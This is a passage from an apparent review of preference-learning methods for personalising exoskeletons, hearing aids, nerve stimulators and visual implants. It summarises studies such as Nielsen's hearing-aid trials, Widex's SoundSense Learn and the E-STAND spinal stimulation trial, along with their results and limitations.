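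These studies measured energy rather than preference, so they don't show that the preferred setting changes as the wearer improves, though it plausibly could. A beginner may like gentle assistance because strong assistance is unsettling, then want more after learning to relax into it. The software might still treat answers from the first session as firm evidence, even though the wearer now walks differently. The drift models described in the previous section could give those answers less weight, but none of the exoskeleton methods described here includes one.

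A simpler precaution is to let the wearer practice with a range of settings first, then repeat the fit after a few days of use. Nine minutes of comparisons or eleven of self-tuning is easy to repeat, but a long session with a breathing mask is much less practical to repeat. If the second fit gives a different setting, the wearer should compare the two blind, because both may be equally good. Energy use changed so little when Schäfer and colleagues altered the timings that two sessions could easily end at different settings that save the same energy.

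### Other speeds and loads

Even a stable preference may apply only to the conditions in which the wearer expressed it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the preferred torque grew with walking speed. Each person completed the procedure three times, making 60 comparisons in total.

Some of those questions may be unnecessary. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, collected preferences from nine healthy adults using an ankle device at different walking speeds and an elbow device with different loads and levels of fatigue. A person's preferences tended to be more alike under similar conditions. The researchers therefore added the conditions as inputs to the Gaussian process, so that answers given under one condition also inform its predictions for similar conditions.

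They tested this on answers they had already collected, using only five settings per condition. They compared the resulting utility estimates for each person and condition with estimates based on all the data. The average correlation was 0.720 for the ankle when the model shared answers between conditions, against 0.644 when it treated each condition separately. For the elbow, the figures were 0.526 and 0.476. To do as well without sharing, the software would have needed about eight settings per condition for the ankle and about six for the elbow.

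In simulations where preferences at different speeds were only weakly related, sharing information across speeds made the estimates worse. A new wearer's first few answers aren't enough to tell how closely that person's preferences are related. Baek and colleagues say they haven't yet tested whether sharing improves the fit when the software uses it to choose settings during a session.

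## Fitting hearing aids by listening to two settings

A hearing-aid wearer can switch between two settings in a moment while the same music or speech plays, which takes much less effort than walking with one exoskeleton setting and then another. Comparisons could also make up for a weakness in how clinics fit hearing aids.

Clinics start with a formula called a prescription, which converts an audiogram, a chart of the quietest tone a person can hear at each of several frequencies, into gain, the amplification at each frequency in decibels (dB). Prescriptions suit an average wearer, but tastes differ. *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021) cites a summary of 189 adults whose preferred gain varied by about 15 dB, even without the most extreme cases. HearingTracker's *WSA's Sound Preference* reports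 that, in a manufacturer's studies with 276 people, listeners fell into groups by the sound they preferred, but hearing loss, age, lifestyle and experience essentially couldn't predict what an individual would like.

Wearers also don't always report problems to the clinic. Nielsen notes that first-time wearers often accept a poor setting because they assume the professional knows how it should sound, and cites a survey in which more than 10% of hearing aids ended up unused in a drawer. When wearers compare two settings, they don't have to realize that something is wrong.

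### Nielsen's trials

Nielsen's software models the wearer's utilities with a Gaussian process. Each question compares the best setting so far with a new one, and the wearer moves a slider to show which they prefer and by how much. The response model treats the slider's position as a number between 0 and 1. The expected position follows the probit curve, and a separate parameter sets how widely answers scatter around it. In an artificial example, the software needed fewer slider answers than plain choices.

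To pick the new setting, the software calculates its expected improvement as

*s*φ(*m*/*s*) + *m*Φ(*m*/*s*)

where *m* is the new setting's estimated utility minus that of the current best, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference. The ordinary version of the rule sometimes compares a setting with itself, because it considers only the uncertainty about the new setting. Suppose the best setting has an estimated utility of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and an unfamiliar, unrelated setting has 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary rule scores the best setting at 0.24 and the unfamiliar one at 0.20, so it picks the best setting again. In Nielsen's version, the best setting scores zero, because it can't improve on itself, and the unfamiliar one scores 0.26.

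Ten people with hearing loss took part in each of two trials, six of them in both. In the first trial, two parameters adjusted the prescribed gain, giving 1,681 possible settings. Participants heard the same 32 seconds of music over and over. After ten practice questions, they completed two runs of 30 comparisons. They then made 20 blind choices between a setting from one of the runs and the original prescription.

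Eight of the ten chose their own setting at least 18 times out of 20. Of the other two, one couldn't reliably tell the settings apart, and one kept switching between preferring a rich, resonant sound and a flat, neutral one. For both, the expected improvement from further questions never settled near zero, so the software could have warned that it hadn't found a good setting.

The second trial adjusted four frequency bands directly, with 83,521 possible settings. Nine of the ten people significantly preferred their own setting to the prescription. The exception was the person who had kept switching in the first trial.

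Nielsen's figure of 10 to 20 comparisons, or 5 to 10 minutes, comes from the preference model, which looked much the same halfway through a successful run as at the end. The blind choices don't test this figure directly, because the settings came from full runs of 30 comparisons.

A person's two runs didn't always lead to the same setting. One person's settings differed by nearly 30 dB at one frequency, but the hearing aid doesn't apply these numbers directly, so the sound differed there by less than 5 dB. Two people said the options in their second run sounded noticeably worse, so Nielsen used their first settings for the blind choices. Several participants also seemed tired by then.

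The prescription was a fairly weak baseline, since no professional had fine-tuned it and people compared it with their own setting on the same clip they had used to find that setting. The trials therefore don't show whether comparisons beat a professional's adjustments, or whether the settings suit other music or speech. They also don't show that the selection rule helped, since nobody was given randomly chosen comparisons. In a separate experiment with a five-band equalizer, Nielsen found a significant benefit from choosing which settings to present, but those listeners gave ratings.

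### Fifteen presets

Over-the-counter hearing aids are sold without a professional fitting, so the wearer needs a quick way to find a suitable setting. In *Personalizing over-the-counter hearing aids using pairwise comparisons*, Vyas, Brummet and colleagues (2021) describe a system in which a full setting consists of 24 numbers, the sound levels at the eardrum for eight frequencies at each of three loudness levels. They reduced the choice to 15 presets before asking any questions.

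1. The researchers took 934 audiograms that represent Americans with mild to moderate hearing loss, and calculated a prescription for each.
2. Software grouped similar prescriptions and averaged each group to make a preset.
3. The researchers increased the number of groups until 95% of people had a preset within 5 dB of their prescription at every frequency. This took 15.

If people never contradicted themselves, 14 comparisons would be enough to find the best of 15 presets. To measure how consistent people are, the researchers had 35 people with hearing loss listen to sentences and compare all 105 pairs of presets four times each. The median participant gave the same answer all four times for only 41% of the pairs, and chose each preset twice for 19%. Random answers would give 12.5% and 37.5%. Only eight of the 35 people had a preset that beat all the others.

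Vyas and colleagues therefore score a preset by its chance of beating another one picked at random, and treat the search as a dueling bandit problem. Their algorithm first has the wearer compare a few widely spaced presets (five in ten questions, for example). It averages the positions of these presets, weighted by their scores, to predict roughly where the ideal setting lies. It then compares the best presets so far with those nearest the predicted point, and drops any that are unlikely to win.

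In simulations based on the 35 people's answers, half the sessions had found a preset within 0.05 of the best score after 25 questions. The better of two existing algorithms needed 50 questions to do the same. Jensen, Vyas and colleagues simulated five simpler methods in *Evaluation of Hearing Aid Personalization Algorithms*, using 28 people's answers, and all five were inaccurate after 5 to 15 comparisons. After 20, the best one picked one of the person's three favorite presets 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

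No one in these studies used the algorithms to fit a hearing aid, and the simulated people were probably too consistent. If a participant had given the same answer four times, the simulation assumed they would always give it, but someone who is guessing will give four matching answers one time in eight.

#### What the presets leave out

The 95% figure is the share of people with a preset close to their prescription, which may not be close to what they like. Only 18 of the 35 participants preferred a preset within 5 dB of their own prescription. Because every preset is an average of prescriptions, someone who wants far less treble than any prescription would give them can't get it. The researchers also checked the 5 dB limit only for medium-level sounds, so the presets may fit less well for soft and loud sounds.

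Even a person with ordinary tastes may have an ideal setting that falls between two presets. When Vyas and colleagues repeatedly simulated the same person's answers, different presets sometimes won, but the winners tended to be close together, as one would expect if the ideal lay among them. The software can offer only the nearest preset, however many questions the person answers.

More presets would reduce this loss but require more questions. *Estimating hearing aid fitting presets with machine learning–based clustering strategies* (Belitz, Ali and Hansen, 2021) proposes another solution, using a preset as a starting point. A few comparisons between small variations on that preset could then recover some of the missing detail.

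### Tuning each band separately

Software can also ask fewer questions without making the settings coarser by treating each frequency band separately. Eight gain levels in each of five bands give 32,768 combinations, but only 28 pairs of levels within a band. *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning* (Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz, 2024) uses a separate Gaussian process for each band. The two options in a question can differ in several bands at once, and the software uses the answer to update all the bands' models together.

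Eight people with hearing loss compared pairs of settings while listening to sentences in background chatter. They finished 28 comparisons in under ten minutes. The researchers' earlier method took about 200 comparisons and an hour, even though it offered only three levels per frequency band. In a later test, participants preferred their own settings about six times as often as the prescribed ones. Their own settings didn't appear to make speech harder to understand, but each person heard only 25 words with each setting, too few to reveal a small effect.

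The saving depends on assuming that bands don't interact, so that the best amount of treble is the same whatever the bass. Suppose a wearer wants bass and treble to match, both low or both high. Averaged over the bass settings, low treble wins as often as high treble, so a separate treble model learns nothing. The software could then recommend high treble with low bass, which the wearer dislikes.

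Ni and colleagues tested the assumption only on simulated listeners, who preferred whichever gain curve was closer to a single ideal curve. Interactions between bands are unlikely to matter much in such a test. They probably matter in real hearing aids, since Nielsen suspected that one participant could barely hear changes at 2,000 Hz because of how the other bands were set.

Some of the final settings in Ni and colleagues' trial were also uneven. One person's setting added 12 dB to the prescription between 500 and 1,000 Hz, removed 9 dB in the next band up, and added 9 dB in the band above that. The person may have liked this, but noisy estimates would produce similar jumps, because the separate models don't constrain neighboring bands to have similar adjustments.

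### A comparison method already on sale

The manufacturer Widex sells hearing aids with a version of Nielsen's method called SoundSense Learn. A wearer who dislikes the sound in some situation can open a phone app, compare pairs of settings and save the result. The app adjusts the gain for bass, middle and treble in 13 steps each, which makes 2,197 possible settings. The wearer makes at most 24 comparisons, and the app stops earlier if it predicts no further improvement.

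The company's own claims are mostly about use and satisfaction. Widex reported in Hearing Review (2021) that wearers had used the feature hundreds of thousands of times since 2018. Balling and colleagues, who work for Widex and its parent company, describe a survey of 118 wearers, of whom 53 had tried the feature. More than 70% of those 53 had noticed an improvement in at least one situation. But they weren't comparing settings blind, and taking part in the adjustment may have made them more satisfied regardless of the settings it produced.

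Balling and colleagues also examined 20,000 saved programs and found settings spread across the whole available range. They interpret this as evidence that individuals want different things in different situations, but inconsistent answers would also spread the settings out.

*Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach* (Jensen, Hau and colleagues, 2019) reports a stricter test. (This is a different Jensen from the one who simulated the preset algorithms.) The test took place at an outside laboratory, although Widex paid for it and employed three of the five authors. Twenty experienced hearing-aid wearers used SoundSense Learn in 12 recorded scenes, making 20 comparisons for each. The hearing aids sat on a dummy head, and participants listened through headphones. On another day, they rated recordings made with different settings, and neither they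 nor the researchers knew which setting was which. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Hearing aid's automatic setting | Setting from comparisons | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality of music | 60.0 | 66.5 | Yes |
| Comfort, all four scenes | 45.2 | 49.6 | No |
| Comfort, traffic noise only | 43.8 | 54.1 | Yes |
| Clarity of speech | 48.6 | 49.5 | No |

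Speech may have improved so little because the automatic setting already suited it, or because the app doesn't change features such as noise reduction. An earlier test in Widex's own laboratory found a larger benefit for comfort, of almost 20 points.

Eighteen of the 20 people rated their own settings higher on at least one of the three qualities, but coin tosses would produce 17 or 18. Six people rated them higher on all three, which is a better sign because coin tosses would produce two or three. Two people rated their own settings lower on all three, probably because their comparisons had been too inconsistent for the software to learn from. On average, participants added about 5 dB of bass. They might have added less if they had worn the hearing aids and heard their own voices through them.

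Widex employees wrote or co-wrote all of these reports. Independent researchers could run a more practical trial, comparing SoundSense Learn with a professional's fine-tuning as judged by wearers over several weeks of daily life.

### From the laboratory to daily life

Dahlquist, Larsson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting individual hearing-aid preference in the field using laboratory paired comparisons*, tested whether choices in a laboratory match preferences in daily life. Twenty people tried two gain settings for two weeks in a double-blind trial and kept a diary of which they preferred in different situations. They also compared the settings in the laboratory. The laboratory and daily-life results seemed to agree for the group as a whole, but the laboratory comparisons did not effectively predict which setting an individual preferred in daily life, which is what fitting a hearing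 aid requires.

More realistic tasks may help laboratory preferences match those in daily life. *LEAP, a new laboratory test for evaluating auditory preference* (Smeds, Dahlquist and colleagues, 2019) describes a later study involving four of the same researchers. Ten people compared two settings in daily life for two weeks, with a phone prompting them every 90 minutes. They then compared the same settings in the laboratory while holding conversations, watching television and vacuuming up macaroni. Eight had the same overall preference in the laboratory as in daily life.

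The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. After the two weeks, eight of the ten people chose the same setting to keep, so predicting that setting for everyone would have been about as accurate as using the laboratory test. Participants also had two weeks to form a preference before the test, and the settings kept the same program numbers throughout, so people may have stuck with a favorite.

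Preferences also depended on what people were doing. People generally preferred one setting for conversation and television, and the other for listening passively or keeping track of their surroundings. Almost half of the reports from daily life involved the latter two activities, but the laboratory test consisted mostly of conversation. A setting chosen in a session that uses only speech or music could therefore work well for those sounds but poorly for much of the day.

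Asking the questions in daily life, as SoundSense Learn does, avoids this problem, but the surroundings may change while the person switches between the options. Covering many situations can also take a long time. Vyas and colleagues describe an earlier phone-based system, HALIC, that learned when each wearer wanted directional microphones and noise suppression. This took about 200 comparisons over four weeks.

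## Programming nerve stimulators and visual implants

An implanted stimulator sends small electrical pulses to the spinal cord, the brain or the eye. Someone has to choose which electrodes to use, how many pulses they deliver per second (the frequency, in hertz), how long each pulse lasts (the pulse width) and how strong it is (the amplitude). If each of 16 electrodes can be positive, negative or off, there are about 43 million patterns before anyone chooses the timing. Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues put the number of possible settings for a 16-electrode spinal implant in the trillions (*Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, 2021).

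Comparing settings takes longer than with a hearing aid. A brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease takes several minutes to affect muscle stiffness, and a person with a spinal implant may need a whole day to judge a setting. Some effects are subtle, and a change in mood may be apparent only to the patient.

The software also can't test settings freely, because too much current can cause pain or other side effects. Researchers limit this risk by capping the current, having a clinician watch each change, or letting patients set the amplitude themselves.

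### A year of daily comparisons

Zhao and colleagues tuned spinal cord stimulators for five people in the E-STAND clinical trial. All five had been injured for more than a year and had motor-complete injuries, meaning they couldn't voluntarily move the muscles controlled from below the injury. Stimulation can restore some voluntary movement in such people, but the best setting varies from person to person.

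Clinicians first chose the electrodes, using muscle recordings and each participant's preference. The software then tuned frequency and pulse width, while participants controlled the amplitude.

1. At each monthly visit, the clinic loaded 15 settings into the stimulator, the most it could hold. Some were for leg movement and others for automatic body functions such as blood pressure.
2. At home, the participant used one movement setting a day, following a calendar, and did leg exercises with it. They didn't know its frequency or pulse width, and settings from earlier months came back under new numbers.
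3. At the end of the day, they said in an online survey whether the setting was better than the previous day's. They could also compare it with any other setting they had used since the last visit.
4. At the end of the month, the software fitted a Gaussian process to all the comparisons so far and chose settings for the next visit. In a month with nine movement settings, six were usually new and three were old favorites.

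#### Choosing a month's settings at once

The software scored each setting by its upper confidence bound, which is the estimated utility plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the multiple is 1, a familiar setting with an estimated utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.7, while an untried setting with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1.0. The software would try the second one, because it could plausibly be much better.

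To keep the month's settings varied, Zhao and colleagues' software built the batch one setting at a time. For each candidate, it simulated a comparison with the most promising setting tried so far, refitted the model as if the participant had given the simulated answer, and added up the resulting upper confidence bounds. It added the candidate with the highest total to the batch, then repeated the process with the rest.

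The order of the settings mattered too, because the participant compared each day's setting with the previous day's. The researchers used a "hub-and-spoke" order, in which the hubs are the settings with the highest estimated utilities and every comparison includes at least one hub. With hubs A, B and C and new settings 1 to 6, the order could be A, 1, B, 2, C, 3, A, 4, B, 5, C, 6, A. In 13 days, each new setting is compared with two different hubs. The participant also spends seven of those days on a setting they already like, which matters when the comparisons are part of a treatment. The drawback is that no two new settings are compared directly.

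*Batch Bayesian optimization design for optimizing a neurostimulator* had already proposed a similar approach in 2020. That approach chooses groups of settings between visits and has a rule for stopping early, but the paper tested it only in simulation.

#### How well the model predicted choices

Zhao and colleagues checked the preference models in two ways. In cross-validation, they fitted each model to four fifths of a participant's comparisons and predicted the rest. The models predicted 71.5% correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a fairly easy test, because the comparisons left out often involved favorites that appeared many times in the comparisons used for fitting.

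The second test used new comparisons. Participants tried nine or ten familiar settings in a row, then the same settings in a different order. After a 30-second leg exercise with each setting, they compared it with the previous one. Average accuracy was 65.6%. The models correctly predicted 62 of 96 choices, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 74%. For one participant, the model did worse than guessing. Accuracy averaged 72% on comparisons involving the four settings each participant had used most often at home.

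Some of the errors must come from inconsistent answers, which even a perfect model couldn't predict. The new comparisons may also have measured something slightly different from the judgments used for training. Those judgments covered whole days and could reflect comfort or muscle spasms, but in the test participants judged only half a minute of leg movement.

These models also had far more data than a few dozen answers, since every participant provided at least 220 comparisons. Accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points higher for each additional 100 comparisons a person provided, but people who provided more may also have been more consistent. When the researchers cut everyone's data to 220 comparisons, the models still predicted better for people whose answers were less noisy.

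The study shows that the software learned something about each person's preferences. It had no group with settings chosen at random or by a clinician, so it does not show that the software's choice of settings helped.

#### The link to movement

Motion sensors measured how powerfully participants moved their legs during the daily exercise. Zhao and colleagues compared this movement score with the model's estimated utility for the setting in use, rescaled from 0 to 1 for each person. In their fitted formula, the movement score rises from 0.49 for the least preferred settings to 0.90 at a utility of about 0.77, then falls slightly to 0.85 for the most preferred.

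Part of this link is due to time, because movement improved over roughly the first seven months while the software was also finding better settings. In a formula that accounts for the month, the best movement score is about 35% higher than the score for the least preferred settings, rather than 83%.

People did the exercise before answering, so it isn't surprising that they preferred settings that helped them move. The leveling off is more informative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants also cared about precise control, comfort and fewer spasms, which the movement score doesn't measure. One participant's best setting overall was 40 hertz with a pulse width of 450 microseconds, but for posture and spasms it was 36 hertz and 400 microseconds.

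Movement scores fell somewhat toward the end of the trial. The stimulation may have become less effective, or participants may have moved on from large movements to fine ones, which score lower. If their goals changed, their preferences probably changed too, but the software used none of the drift models described earlier and weighted answers from the first and last months equally.

### Comparing today with yesterday

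A person who compares two days has to remember how yesterday's setting felt and ignore everything else that differed between the days, such as how well they slept. Suppose they would pick the better of two settings 88% of the time under identical conditions. If differences between days add as much variance as all the other noise, they would pick it 80% of the time. The optional comparisons are harder still, because they can involve a day as far back as the start of the month. Zhao and colleagues treated all comparisons as equally reliable. The software could instead use a lower scale for comparisons with a longer gap, and estimate from the data how much lower it should be.

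Comparing settings back to back would rely less on memory, as in the test with 30-second exercises, but it would miss effects that take hours to appear. Trying each setting for a week would capture those effects, and averaging over the week would reduce the influence of good and bad days by a factor of about 2.6 if they are independent, but the person would have to remember the whole week.

*Efficacy and safety of single-trajectory posterior subthalamic area and subthalamic nucleus* used a schedule of this kind for six people with dystonic tremor, a movement disorder that causes shaking. Over two months, the patients switched among three brain stimulation programs at home, keeping each for at least a week, and the clinic then turned off the programs they didn't prefer. Five of the six chose the program that stimulated both target areas. With only three programs, patients could return to each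 one and didn't need software to choose the order. Trying 15 settings once each, for at least a week at a time, would take more than three months.

### When patients prefer a setting that treats less

The obvious goal of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is to reduce symptoms as much as possible. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) tested whether patients prefer the setting that does this. They varied only the stimulation frequency and measured rigidity, or muscle stiffness, with a motorized handle that turned the patient's forearm back and forth and recorded the resistance.

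Two people took part while off their medication. On the first visit, the researchers measured rigidity at 30 frequencies for one person and 36 for the other, which took about four hours. On the second, they measured it at four fixed frequencies and at eight more that software chose in search of the lowest rigidity. Each measurement followed four minutes of stimulation. After each new frequency, the person said whether they preferred it to the previous one, taking into account "symptom reduction but also side effects". This gave 11 comparisons per person.

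| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in everyday use | 125 Hz | 150 Hz |
| Frequency with the least rigidity | 155 Hz | 185 Hz |
| Preferred frequency | 70 Hz | 89 Hz |

Each person's rigidity was lowest at the highest frequency they could tolerate or the researchers tested. But both people preferred much lower frequencies, which still achieved about 80% of the maximum reduction in rigidity. Louie and colleagues suggest that higher frequencies may have had side effects the handle couldn't measure, such as changes in mood or difficulty finding words.

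For Participant 2, there may have been little conflict between preference and treatment. The rigidity model couldn't clearly distinguish the best frequency from others up to 100 hertz lower, and 89 hertz falls just inside that range. For Participant 1, the range was only 53 hertz wide, so 70 hertz seems to mean accepting more stiffness.

Eleven answers are also weak evidence of which frequency a person likes best. The software picked frequencies to learn about rigidity, so the participants may have answered few useful questions about preference. Nobody checked the result by having the participants compare their preferred frequency with their everyday one without knowing which was which.

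#### Preference as a medical target

When the target is the patient's preference, the clinician doesn't have to combine rigidity, speech and mood into one score. That would require deciding how much relief from stiffness justifies a given loss of fluency. The patient weighs these effects when they answer, and different patients can weigh them differently.

However, patients can only weigh the effects they notice during the trial. In five minutes at each frequency, they won't notice a side effect that builds up over weeks or learn that a stronger setting drains the battery sooner. They may also undervalue a benefit they can't feel, just as exoskeleton wearers barely notice changes in the energy they use.

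A reasonable compromise is to use measurements to set the limits and the patient's preferences to choose within them. A clinician could rule out frequencies that leave too much rigidity or cause harm, then have the patient compare the rest. If the patient keeps choosing settings at the edge of the permitted range, the clinician should find out why before widening it.

### Tuning a simulated retinal implant

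A retinal implant stimulates surviving cells in the eyes of people who have lost their sight. Each electrode produces a spot of light called a phosphene, which may look round to one person and like a long streak to another. The implant therefore needs a different stimulation pattern for each person to show the same image.

*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (Granley, Chalk and colleagues, 2023) simulates an implant with 225 electrodes. Each electrode has its own frequency, amplitude and pulse duration, so a single image requires 675 numbers. No one could tune that many numbers by comparisons, and the tuning would have to start again for every new image. The researchers reduced the problem to 13 numbers that describe the person, including the size and elongation of their phosphenes and the exact position of the implant.

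1. A model of the retina predicts what a person with given values of the 13 parameters will see for any pattern of stimulation.
2. A neural network, the encoder, learns to do the reverse. It takes an image and the 13 parameters, and calculates the stimulation that should make the person see that image.
3. For a new person, the software proposes two sets of parameters. The encoder uses each to produce its own version of the same handwritten digit, and the person picks the better one.
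4. The software updates a Gaussian process over the 13 parameters and chooses the next pair with the champion-and-challenger rule.

Once the software has found good parameters, the encoder can use them for any image. The length scale and other properties of the Gaussian process were fixed in advance, based on 600 random comparisons from each of ten other simulated patients.

#### The simulated patients

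Granley and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated patients. Each one compared the two predicted images with the target using an error measure that combines differences between pixels with differences in higher-level features. They chose the first image with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*e*₂ − *e*₁)/0.01))

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors of the two images. This is the Bradley–Terry model with utility equal to minus the error and a scale of 100.

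The images were good after 20 comparisons, and after about 75 they were close to the best the encoder could produce. The average final error was 0.071, compared with 0.05 when the encoder used the person's true parameters and between 0.25 and 1.1 with guessed ones. Tuning improved the images for 99 of the 100 patients.

The method worked well with moderate noise. But when two thirds of the answers were nearly random, it did about as well as guessing the parameters, or slightly better.

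#### Seventeen sighted people

In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated patients with 17 students with normal vision. The software gave each student random values for the 13 parameters and showed on a monitor what an implant user with those values should see. The target was described only in words, such as "number eight". A monitor can't show painfully bright light, so a number next to each image gave its brightness, with 2 as the ideal.

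The students made 60 comparisons to tune the encoder, then 39 more to evaluate it against an encoder with average parameters and a conventional "naive" method, which converts the brightness of each part of the image into the strength of the current. The researchers ran the procedure under three conditions.

| Condition | Students who preferred the tuned version | Typical chance of choosing it over the naive method |
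|---|---|---|
| Main | 16 of 17 | 99.9% |
| Encoder wrong by up to 300% about the current needed to see anything | 17 of 17 | 99% |
| Parameters outside the range used to train the encoder | 14 of 17 | 88% |

The right-hand column converts the average log odds that Schoinas and colleagues report into probabilities. The naive method is easy to beat because it often produced shapes that nobody could recognize. Comparing the tuned encoder with one that uses average parameters is a better test of personal tuning, and students significantly preferred the tuned encoder in that comparison too. Tuning helped most when the phosphenes were large and elongated.

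### What the gap between people and simulations means

The students did much worse than the simulated patients on the software's error measure. Their final error in the main condition was 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the simulation. That is close to 0.25, the simulation's best result with guessed parameters and no comparisons. The simulated patients had answered more questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Schoinas and colleagues think the students weren't trying to minimize this error. A student who wants to recognize an eight may prefer a clear shape with the wrong brightness to a blurred one whose pixels are closer to the target on average.

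They also calculated which image the simulated patient would have chosen in each comparison. The students made the same choice only about 50% of the time, which is what chance would produce. Some disagreement is inevitable because the simulated patient answers partly at random. In 38% of the comparisons in Granley and colleagues' main simulation, it had between a 35% and a 65% chance of choosing either image. Two simulated patients with identical preferences would therefore have matched on at most 83% of comparisons. The students' match rate was far below that limit, so the simulation predicted their individual answers poorly.

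The match does not show that the students answered at random. Random answers would be unlikely to produce an encoder that nearly everyone preferred to the one with average parameters, and the error fell as the students answered. They may have followed a consistent standard that differed from the simulated one. Or they may have agreed with the simulation on easy pairs and disagreed on hard ones, which a single average would not reveal.

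Repeating some of the pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If students gave the same answer 90% of the time, they would be using a different standard consistently. If they gave the same answer close to 50% of the time, most of the pairs would have been too similar to judge. It would also help to compare how often their choices matched the error measure on pairs with large and small differences in error.

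Asking more questions can average out noise but can't correct a wrong standard. Adding random errors to a simulated person's answers, as Granley and colleagues did, tests only the effect of noise. The number of comparisons a simulated patient needs is therefore an unreliable guide to how many a real person will need, as it was for the robot movements that volunteers found clumsy despite their high scores.

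The students also had an easier task than implant users would. Real phosphenes fade, but the students looked at still images that didn't, and no setting could hurt them.

### Tests with implant users

The first results from blind people come from implants in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and each study had only one participant. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of neural encoding strategies for visual neuroprostheses* (Beyeler, Granley and colleagues, 2025), a blind volunteer judged which of two stimulation patterns looked brighter, while the software varied the timing of the pulses and kept the total current constant. The volunteer could see phosphenes at a lower electrical charge with the tuned patterns than with the standard ones. The paper, a conference abstract, doesn't give the number of comparisons, so it can't show whether a few dozen would be enough.

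*Bayesian optimization of cortical neuroprosthetic vision using perceptual feedback* (Küçükoğlu, Soo and colleagues, 2025) used ratings instead. A 27-year-old blind man rated how well he saw the phosphenes from 0 (nothing) to 7, while the software adjusted the current on 40 electrodes, searching within a trust region around the best setting so far. For safety, the current was limited to 50 microamps per electrode and 500 in total.

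He gave 230 ratings in 20 minutes. His ratings averaged about 2.6 points higher than in a session with random settings. But the random session came second, when he may have been tired or his brain may have adapted to the stimulation. His ratings had already begun to fall late in the first session, even though the total current stayed about the same.

The software soon reached the 500-microamp limit and stayed there, because he generally preferred brighter phosphenes. The choice of electrodes still mattered, since two random settings at the same limit each received a rating of only 2. Because a search based on preference can push the current to its maximum, it needs a firm safety limit or a penalty for using more current. Beyeler and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the current constant.

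Küçükoğlu and colleagues suggest using comparisons instead of ratings in future work. Adaptation could still make the second of two stimuli look dimmer, so the software would have to randomize their order.

Another approach relies less on the person's answers. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* used an implant that stimulates the brain and records from it, and tuned the stimulation to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity. Herrick (2026), in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain*, reports that one blind person took part. The recordings predicted what the person saw much better than the stimulation settings alone. The recordings can't show which of two images the person would find more useful, but they could reduce the number of questions the person has to answer. If two settings produce similar brain activity,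 the resulting images probably look similar, so a preference model could apply an answer about one setting to the other.
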